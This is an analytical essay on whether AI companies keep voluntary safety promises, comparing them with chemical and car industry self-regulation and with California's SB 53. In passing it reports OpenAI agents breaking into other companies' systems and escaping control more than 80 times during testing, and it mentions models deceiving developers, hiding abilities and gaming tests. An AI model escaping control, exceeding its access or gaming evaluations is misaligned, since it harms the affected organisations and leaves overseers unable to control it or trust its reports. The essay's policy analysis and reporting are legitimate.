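According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% but needed 23.7% more computing power. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. These figures come from research done before Claude Opus 4 launched. For the model itself, Anthropic described the extra computing only as "moderate".

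A later version of the filters adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. It monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation with a check that needs very little computation, and sends only suspicious conversations to a more powerful classifier. For a company that spends a hypothetical $1 billion a year running its models, the cost of filtering would fall from $237 million to about $10 million. Anthropic had a commercial reason to look for this saving, but it would have had less reason if it had felt free to switch the filters off.

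The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. Karnofsky describes work that involved much of the company: engineers had to build the classifiers into the product, other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate requests the classifiers blocked, and partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Anthropic also limited the burden through its interpretation of the promise, arguing in its safeguards report that the policy didn't require measures whose costs were out of proportion to their benefits.

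### Whether the policy deserves the credit

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak for these dangerous uses without something much like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of it, and busy people in other departments knew that the company had publicly set the goal. The safeguards report also helped. When somebody proposes to weaken a filter, he writes, colleagues often point out that they will have to explain the change in the next update. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort, which makes his praise more credible.

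This is still one company's experience, told by someone who helped run the policy. Anthropic says some other companies have adopted similar filters against biological weapons, and sees this as a sign that its example worked. It could equally mean that companies build such filters once their models become capable enough, in which case Anthropic might have built them anyway.

### From one framework to twelve

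Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and METR counted twelve by December 2025. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within a few months of its own. That timing is fair for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months, publishing its framework the same month as the Seoul summit.

The Seoul deadline probably influenced the five companies that published frameworks around that time, including Meta, more than Anthropic's example did. No American law yet required a framework, so a voluntary promise seems to have changed what several large companies did. But the companies weren't acting entirely of their own accord, because governments had asked for the promise and were hosting the summit where it was due.

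Many AI companies made demanding promises in writing. By METR's count, all twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models, and eleven covered the security of weights. Nine set conditions for stopping a release and eight for stopping development.

Other promised practices spread too, though mostly among the leading companies. In 2024 Meta's rewards for reporting flaws left out jailbreaks. By July 2026 they covered catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute, which also praised OpenAI for its use of outside testers. But the institute gave four of the nine companies in its index an F for risk assessment, including the Seoul signatories Mistral and Z.ai. Rewards and outside testing are also plainly useful to a company, since paying a stranger $26,000 for reporting a serious flaw costs much less than learning about it from an attacker.

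### The Mythos release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release it to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their software first. Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

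No earlier promise required the decision. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment six weeks before, and its *System Card* (2026) states that the decision "does not stem from" its policy's requirements.

The known government pressure came later, when Anthropic wanted wider access than the government did. At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more companies, for a total of roughly 120, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) adds that the two sides had just begun to mend relations after a dispute over military use of the company's software.

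Anthropic later released a successor in two forms, Fable 5 for general use with extra safeguards and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners without some of those safeguards. On 12 June a White House directive banned foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Because the suspension followed a government order, it is not evidence of voluntary restraint.

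Self-interest explains more of the April decision. If criminals had used a new Claude model to attack hospitals or banks, Anthropic's reputation would have suffered badly, and a model too dangerous to release is striking publicity. The company also kept part of the market, because Google Cloud offered the model to selected customers. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* discusses the cynics' question of why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and finds the company's actions understandable given the economics. But Anthropic almost certainly lost sales by restricting the model, and its motives could have been both commercial and sincere.

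Meanwhile, Anthropic may have broken a much easier promise. Its new policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. It published one for Mythos on 7 April, but some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this early access was already a public deployment, which would make the discussion late. The policy didn't define public deployment, so the breach is disputed. It also set a 30-day deadline for risky models in internal use. Staff had been using Mythos for 42 days, but the 30 days began only when Anthropic "determined" that the model was covered, and the policy didn't say when the company had to decide.

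### Evaluators inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

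Anthropic was keeping a promise in this case, since Amodei had committed the company on 12 September to such access, whatever its rivals did. But Anthropic delivered within five weeks, so it was probably already working on the plan when it made the promise, and the promise may have changed little.

OpenAI's reasons are harder to separate. Altman had welcomed Amodei's proposals in September, and days before the announcement OpenAI had signed the Paris Call, which loosely promised support for independent evaluation. OpenAI also needed to regain trust after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July. Both companies also expected legislation, and having a working arrangement of their own gives them some influence over what a law would require.

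Both arrangements burden the companies far less than delaying a model would. The companies risk leaks and embarrassment, but they could still release a model after reading a damning report about it.

### Cheap and costly promises side by side

Much of this record fits the hypothesis that companies keep promises that are easy to keep or good for business and drop the burdensome ones. The burdens listed in the table are rough judgements.

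| Promise | Burden | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Low | Ten of the sixteen original signatories had done so by December 2025, and four had published nothing |
| Publish sabotage risk reports (Anthropic) | Low | Kept in February 2026 |
| Publish safety reports on new models | Low, unless they are due at release | Several late at Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| Keep a model's dishonesty rate below 50% (xAI) | Unknown | Broken |
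| ASL-3 filters (Anthropic) | Moderate, later low | Kept, with a gap for contractors |
| ASL-3 security (Anthropic) | Moderate | Kept after Anthropic narrowed it |
| 20% of computing power for controlling superintelligence (OpenAI) | High | Disputed, but the original team got far less |
| Security against hostile states (Anthropic) | Very high | Turned into a recommendation to the industry |
| Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Very high | Dropped by Anthropic and weakened by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta |

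None of the costly promises clearly survived. Wang and colleagues' scores also suggest that companies were less likely to keep costly promises, since the scores were much higher for public reporting than for protecting model weights. However, Wang and colleagues counted silence about security as failure.

Companies have sometimes failed to keep even promises that were easy to keep. Mistral, for example, did not produce its promised framework, which would have taken very little work to write. Anthropic kept its promise to report on the risk of sabotage by models clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, but in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. Companies probably neglect easy promises when no one on staff is responsible for them and few outsiders would notice.

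Mythos is an exception of another kind, because Anthropic accepted a substantial cost that it had never promised to bear. The hypothesis fits the cases better if the cost of keeping a promise is weighed against everything the company gains by keeping it, including reputation and fewer accidents. But then it can explain almost any outcome, unless somebody estimates the costs and gains in advance. The filters against biological weapons seem inexpensive today partly because Anthropic spent a year or so reducing their cost. Nine promises, four of them made by Anthropic alone, are also too few for a firm conclusion.

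### Why kept and untested promises matter

Leaving out the kept promises would exaggerate both how often promises fail and how much competition explains the failures. Anthropic had strong rivals in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, and in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment, so strong rivals aren't enough on their own to undo a promise. The two cases differ more in how much of a burden the promise placed on the company than in whether it faced competition.

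Counting every unbroken promise as a success would be misleading. Suppose ten companies promise to pause if a model becomes too dangerous for their safeguards, and the only company that ever builds such a model continues anyway. That count would show nine successes, although none of those nine companies ever had to pause.

A promise to pause whose conditions have never been met is therefore poor evidence for either side, because the company might have paused or might have rewritten the promise first. Karnofsky expects a rewrite. He doesn't believe any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he thinks companies that made the promise for show will abandon it once it clearly hurts them. He made this prediction just after helping his own employer get out of the same promise, but no company has yet proved him wrong by pausing for long.

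The ASL-3 promise is better evidence than any number of untested ones because Anthropic reached the point where it applied and largely kept it, even though doing so was burdensome. But it is one case, from a company that employs unusually many people who worry about these risks.

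## Voluntary agreements in other industries

Researchers have studied voluntary promises in the chemical and car industries for decades. They can compare companies that joined a scheme with companies that stayed out, or follow an industry from a failed promise to a binding law. Nobody can yet do either properly for AI. Most, but not all, of their findings support the case for binding law.

### Responsible Care

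In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of the American public had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. The industry's main trade association had responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes covering matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Every member of the association had to adopt it.

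The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a lot in common with AI safety frameworks. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so each company set its own target. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the results. A board member of the industry association that ran the programme described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

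King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether members of the Responsible Care program reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used the reports that US law requires factories to file on how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 to 160 of the companies were members, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

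King and Lenox first weighted emissions by toxicity, based on how much of each chemical a company may spill before it has to report the accident. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far it was above or below the prediction. A plant that was predicted to emit 100 units but emitted 130 would be dirtier than its peers. If it emitted 115 the next year and the prediction stayed the same, it would have improved.

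Members were dirtier than similar companies to begin with. In the main analysis they also improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis of whether companies changed after they joined or left found no significant effect, but few companies did either, so it could easily have missed one. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it reduced its members' pollution.

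Over the same years, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. That total alone doesn't show that Responsible Care succeeded, because after 1990 non-members began improving faster while members continued at about their old rate. One interpretation is that the programme helped by shifting campaigners' attention to the companies outside it.

The comparison has a weakness, because companies choose whether to join. The programme will look worse than it is if companies that find pollution hard to reduce join to get help, and better than it is if companies already planning to cut pollution join for the credit. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using pressures on a company's other plants. For example, local politics in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join, but wouldn't directly change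 what its Louisiana plant emits.

An early draft of the study found no reduction on average, and in some versions of the analysis members' air pollution was 7–9% higher relative to plant size. In the published version, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants polluted 15.9% more than equivalent plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by about 4% a year, so the gap equals roughly four years of progress. The size of the estimate depends on choices in the analysis, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

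The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. By their main method, membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a smaller reduction of about 0.7 per 100 plants. The results for accidents and emissions may differ partly because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, the programme worked best where companies already had a strong interest in keeping their word.

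### What outside certification added

An outside check was the obvious remedy. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed outside certification.

This let researchers compare plants' performance before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average emissions, compared with plants outside the programme. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect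 on accidents. These results can't rule out a small benefit, but they make it hard to argue that certification fixed the programme.

Perhaps certifiers could confirm that a company had the right procedures but had no power over how much pollution it cut. This suggests that audits alone won't fix voluntary AI commitments, since confirming that a company followed a weak safety framework doesn't make the framework stronger.

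### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. It aimed to reduce national releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The nearly 1,300 companies that joined accounted for more than 60% of the releases. They could choose their own targets and faced no penalty for dropping out. The EPA offered participants publicity and certificates.

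According to the EPA's final report (1999), releases fell 55%, from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 672 million in 1995, and the programme reached its 50% goal a year early. Participants cut their releases by 64%, and other companies cut theirs by 40%. Of the 779 companies whose pledges the agency could measure, 593 (76%) met or exceeded them. The other 186 had together pledged to cut 54 million pounds but cut only 14 million.

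It is much less clear how much of this the programme caused. Reductions were measured from 1988, but the programme didn't start until February 1991. *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that about 40% of the reductions reported by 1992 came before the programme began. About 26% came from companies that never joined, and some of those reductions may also be counted in the 40%.

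The EPA's own totals allow a rough test. The table converts them into the average fall in releases per year.

| | 1988–1990 (before) | 1990–1995 (during) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| Participants' lead | 7.2 points | 6.1 points |

The companies that joined had already been cutting their releases faster than the rest. Both groups sped up after 1990, but the gap between them didn't grow, so by this measure joining made little difference.

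A comparison between chemicals is more favourable to the programme. Before the programme began, releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell by 15% and those of other reported chemicals by 14%. From 1990 to 1995, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 47% and those of the others by 25%. Some of the gap is due to an international treaty, because two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer and the United States banned their production from 1996. Releases of the other 15 still fell by 40%.

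So something pushed companies to cut these particular chemicals, including companies that hadn't joined, perhaps the publicity around the list or the fear that the agency would regulate the listed chemicals next. A threat of regulation affects every polluter, so comparing participants with non-participants wouldn't show its effect. The same problem would arise in AI if a company outside the voluntary commitments also improved its safety work because it feared a law.

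Economists still disagree about whether the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program reduced pollution. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, describe an early study that found significant reductions and a later study's argument that the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the program. Only some of the plants had made their own commitments, and those commitments were not associated with lower releases. But *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), which also used plant-level data, found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants.

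Both findings could be right. If companies that joined cleaned up all their plants, including those that made no commitment of their own, Vidovic and Khanna would have found no difference between the plants that committed and those that didn't. They designed their study to exclude the benefit a company gets from good publicity, which may be the main benefit a voluntary programme offers.

Economists could have this argument only because Congress had required companies to report their emissions, even though the targets were voluntary. GAO did complain that companies kept changing how they estimated their waste. King and Lenox say their own research also depended on mandatory reporting and would be almost impossible in many other industries. Someone who is unsure whether AI companies need binding safety rules could still conclude from these cases that those companies need a binding duty to report.

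### Europe's carmakers

The European car industry is the closest of these cases to the argument about AI, because a promise visibly failed and a law replaced it. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to cut average carbon dioxide emissions from its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. This was a 25% cut from the 1995 level of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same level by 2009.

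The target applied to the association's members as a group, so a carmaker could do nothing and hope that others would make up the difference. If they didn't, nobody could say which company had broken the promise. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this kind of free riding as one of the basic problems of self-regulation, because a failure harms the whole industry.

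Just Auto's *Belgium: Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal* reported that emissions fell steeply in the late 1990s but barely changed after 2001. An EU source quoted there expected carmakers to miss the target slightly, with an average of 145 to 148 grams in 2008. The average new car sold in the EU that year actually emitted about 154 grams. Carmakers broke their promise but hardly ignored it, since they delivered roughly 70% of the promised cut.

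Transport & Environment, a campaign group, says in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that recognition of this failure inspired the binding targets. The European Union (2009) described it more gently in the preamble to the new regulation. It recounted the voluntary commitments and accepted that there had been progress toward 140 grams, but said that Europe would not reach its own, stricter goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures.

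The regulation set an average of 130 grams. According to IEA's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, the limit covered 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015, with a target of 95 grams from 2020. Each manufacturer now had its own target and paid a fine for missing it. From 2019 the fine was €95 per car sold for every gram over the target. A company that sold a million cars and missed its target by 2 grams would owe €190 million, far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

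By 2015 the average new car emitted about 120 grams in the official test. Emissions had fallen by nearly 5 grams a year since 2008, roughly double the rate of about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008. The law was only part of the reason. Transport & Environment reports that carmakers introduced a range of fuel-saving models during 2008, before the law was in force, in reaction to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions.

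Between 2001 and 2015, the official emissions of new cars fell by about 30%, but their emissions on the road fell by only about 10%. Carmakers measured official emissions in a laboratory, and they got better at preparing cars for the test. In 2001 a typical new car emitted just under 10% more in everyday driving than its official figure, and by 2015 it emitted about 40% more. The gap had begun to widen under the voluntary agreement, but it grew faster once carmakers faced fines. The EU began to replace the test in 2017.

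This is a serious concern for advocates of binding AI rules, because a fine gives a company a reason to reduce the number that the regulator measures, and the cheapest way to do that may not make anyone safer. AI tests are much newer than emissions tests and probably easier to game, since a company can train a model on questions that resemble the test. Still, the car law did not fail. Emissions on the road fell, and the regulator could fix the test because it already had a law under which to require a better one.

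### When voluntary schemes work

Reviews that cover many schemes reach similar conclusions. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) concluded that the environmental effectiveness of such schemes is "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low". A 2007 article in the magazine *Resources* was slightly more favourable, finding that voluntary programmes can bring limited gains and can make sense where a law lacks political support or would take a long time. But according to the article, it is hard to argue for them "where there is a clear desire for major changes in behavior".

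The nuclear power industry is the best-known exception. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their own plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It oversaw only a small number of companies, and regulation limited the competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of an operator to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

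| Scheme | Who checked | Cost to a company that fell short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Mostly the companies themselves | Embarrassment | No gain on pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Possible loss of certification | No detectable further gain |
| 33/50 | Anyone, using data that companies had to report by law | Missed publicity | Goal met, cause disputed |
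| Carmakers' agreement | Public authorities, using official test results | None for any single company | About 70% of the promised cut |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Industry inspectors, backed by a regulator | Possible shutdown | Successful, by Rees's account |

King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. He added that they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often with the help of third parties, and give members a forum for changing the rules as circumstances change. The experience of the carmakers and the 33/50 programme suggests that programmes should also have a target that outsiders can measure. None of these features is enough alone. The carmakers missed a precise target, and the chemical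 companies showed no further improvement even with certifiers.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The AI commitments only partly meet these conditions. The threat of law was weak in 2025 and has grown since. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can publish what they find, but they can't punish anyone. A group of AI companies would also struggle to punish a member, because competition law often limits the penalties rivals can impose on each other.

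Few AI companies' promises have measurable targets, such as the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks or xAI's limit on dishonesty. Most others are about as open-ended as the chemical industry's "ongoing reduction". In one respect AI companies are easier to hold accountable than the carmakers were, because each made its promises individually and an industry average can't conceal its failure to keep them.

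A dozen frontier AI developers can watch each other more easily than 1,500 chemical companies can. The nuclear operators show that a small group can discipline itself, though they weren't competing hard for each other's customers and had a regulator to back up their self-policing. Having so few companies also rules out the kind of statistics that King and Lenox used, because one unusual firm, such as Anthropic, can change any average.

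AI also changes much faster than these industries did. The carmakers made their promise in 1998, missed it in 2008, and had to meet the binding limit in full only from 2015, 17 years after the promise. The 33/50 programme could use the same list of 17 chemicals throughout, whereas a list of dangerous AI capabilities drawn up in 2023 already needs rewriting. This pace counts against slow laws as much as against voluntary promises. It also partly supports the companies' claim that they need freedom to revise their frameworks, although King had in mind members agreeing on new rules together, and AI companies mostly rewrite theirs alone.

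The hardest difference to get around is that the worst AI harms are rare or have never happened. Toxic releases occur every day, and a factory can estimate them in pounds. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because such rare events are a poor measure of a company's performance. The later study that did detect an effect on accidents used data from almost 3,000 plants over 14 years, and its main estimate implies that plants outside the programme had about four accidents per 100 plants each year. At that rate, a dozen AI companies would have about five accidents in a decade, too few for researchers to tell whether the companies that kept their promises were any safer.

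## What happened once safety frameworks gained legal force

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI companies that ignore their own safety frameworks. This makes it possible to test directly whether law works better than unenforced promises, instead of relying only on comparisons with chemical plants and carmakers. The law has been in force for less than a year, and California has not yet announced a fine under it.

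### Three laws built on the companies' own frameworks

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations and earned over $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside testers. The legislature didn't specify where the thresholds should be or how strong the safeguards should be, so companies still decide both themselves.

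SB 53 also imposes duties that a company can't change by rewriting its framework. A large developer has to:

- publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, summarising the risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part;
- publish any significant change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
- send the state regular confidential summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally;
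- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk.

Employees who assess or manage these risks may report violations to the state's attorney general, and the company cannot legally retaliate. This protection matters because outsiders can rarely see whether a company followed its framework.

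The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of this. It is a little stricter, since companies must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The department has broad power to make rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it might be able to raise the standard without a new statute.

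The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties apply either way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any American state law.

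| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Enforcer | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general and the new office | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

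A company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, 600 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

### How SB 53 would have handled the earlier cases

SB 53 would have settled some of the disputes over voluntary promises. The table assumes that the law had been in force at the time and that the company was large enough for it to apply, except in Mistral's case.

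| Case | Outcome under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Google publishes its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after release | Probably a violation |
| OpenAI publishes no report on GPT-4.1 | Depends on how much computing power OpenAI used to train it |
| xAI exceeds its own limit on dishonesty | A violation, if the limit was in its legal framework |
| OpenAI's safety team gets far less than 20% of computing power | Probably no violation, unless the promise was in the framework |
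| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | No violation, if it publishes the change and its reasons in time |
| Mistral publishes no framework | A violation only if Mistral exceeds both size limits |

Google could have argued that its "experimental" release didn't count, because SB 53 exempts models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them. That would be hard to argue for a model Google had given to all its free users. For GPT-4.1, the state would measure computing power rather than argue about what "frontier" means.

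The law would therefore have helped most with late reports and clear breaches. It does almost nothing about loosened promises, which are the best evidence that competition matters.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone do significant damage through hacking.

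Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with this rating, meant to stop the models themselves from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

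OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its internal experts had found no such autonomy. But the company said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

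According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the report's introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The bloggers Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz thought the framework's wording was clear, as did Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode.

Whether OpenAI broke the law is still disputed. Its claim that the framework was ambiguous is weaker than it would be in an ordinary contract dispute, because OpenAI wrote the framework alone and could have clarified it before the release. SB 53 excuses misleading statements if a company made them reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would first have to decide what the framework required, and could then consider how serious any breach was when setting the penalty.

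Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can bring such a case. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December it had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders can't tell whether the office rejected the complaint, is still investigating or never looked into it.

### Missing risk tiers

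Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI in September of at least three violations that year. In May, OpenAI had published a new document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets three risk tiers for each except manipulation. By the time of the accusation, OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

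OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had tested the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest cyber rating, "Critical". That rating closely resembles the top cyber tier in the new document, so OpenAI can argue that it published the substance under another name. This defence doesn't work for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, according to the Midas Project.

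The wording of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives the company some discretion. OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But it also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. SB 53 requires a company's report on each model to summarise the assessments made under its framework and their results. OpenAI therefore has to explain either where it published the results or why it made no assessment.

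This allegation looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. It depends mainly on whether a summary exists, so the attorney general could largely settle it by reading the published reports.

### A lawsuit under older laws

California took OpenAI to court over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had revealed the attack voluntarily. SB 53 did not require the company to report it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone, and a cyberattack counts only if it causes a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

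In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the cost of the required staff and technology would protect established companies from smaller rivals.

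Bonta's office had opened a formal investigation by then, and it served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

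California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The heading of the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, then failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

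No court has ruled on these allegations. According to the summary in Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI says it published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

The case complicates the argument for new legislation. If Bonta wins on the claim that OpenAI misled people, it would show that ordinary consumer law can punish at least some broken safety promises, and that a company takes a legal risk when it advertises its caution. California had that power before it passed SB 53, but Bonta used it only after a serious incident, and he says he still lacks the facts he needs. A duty to report such incidents promptly would have given him some of those facts earlier.

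Private groups are trying a similar approach. SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek penalties, so in November Public Citizen and three other organisations turned to the unfair-competition law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they seek a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies.

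Bonta also blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This resembles the advocates' account of competition, but so far it is one side's claim about motive. Internal emails and schedules would be much better evidence, and a lawsuit, unlike scoring studies, may bring them out.

### One framework for the regulator, another for the public

Anthropic and OpenAI each now have two safety documents. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary document. According to Gallagher, a critic who writes for the Midas Project, the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

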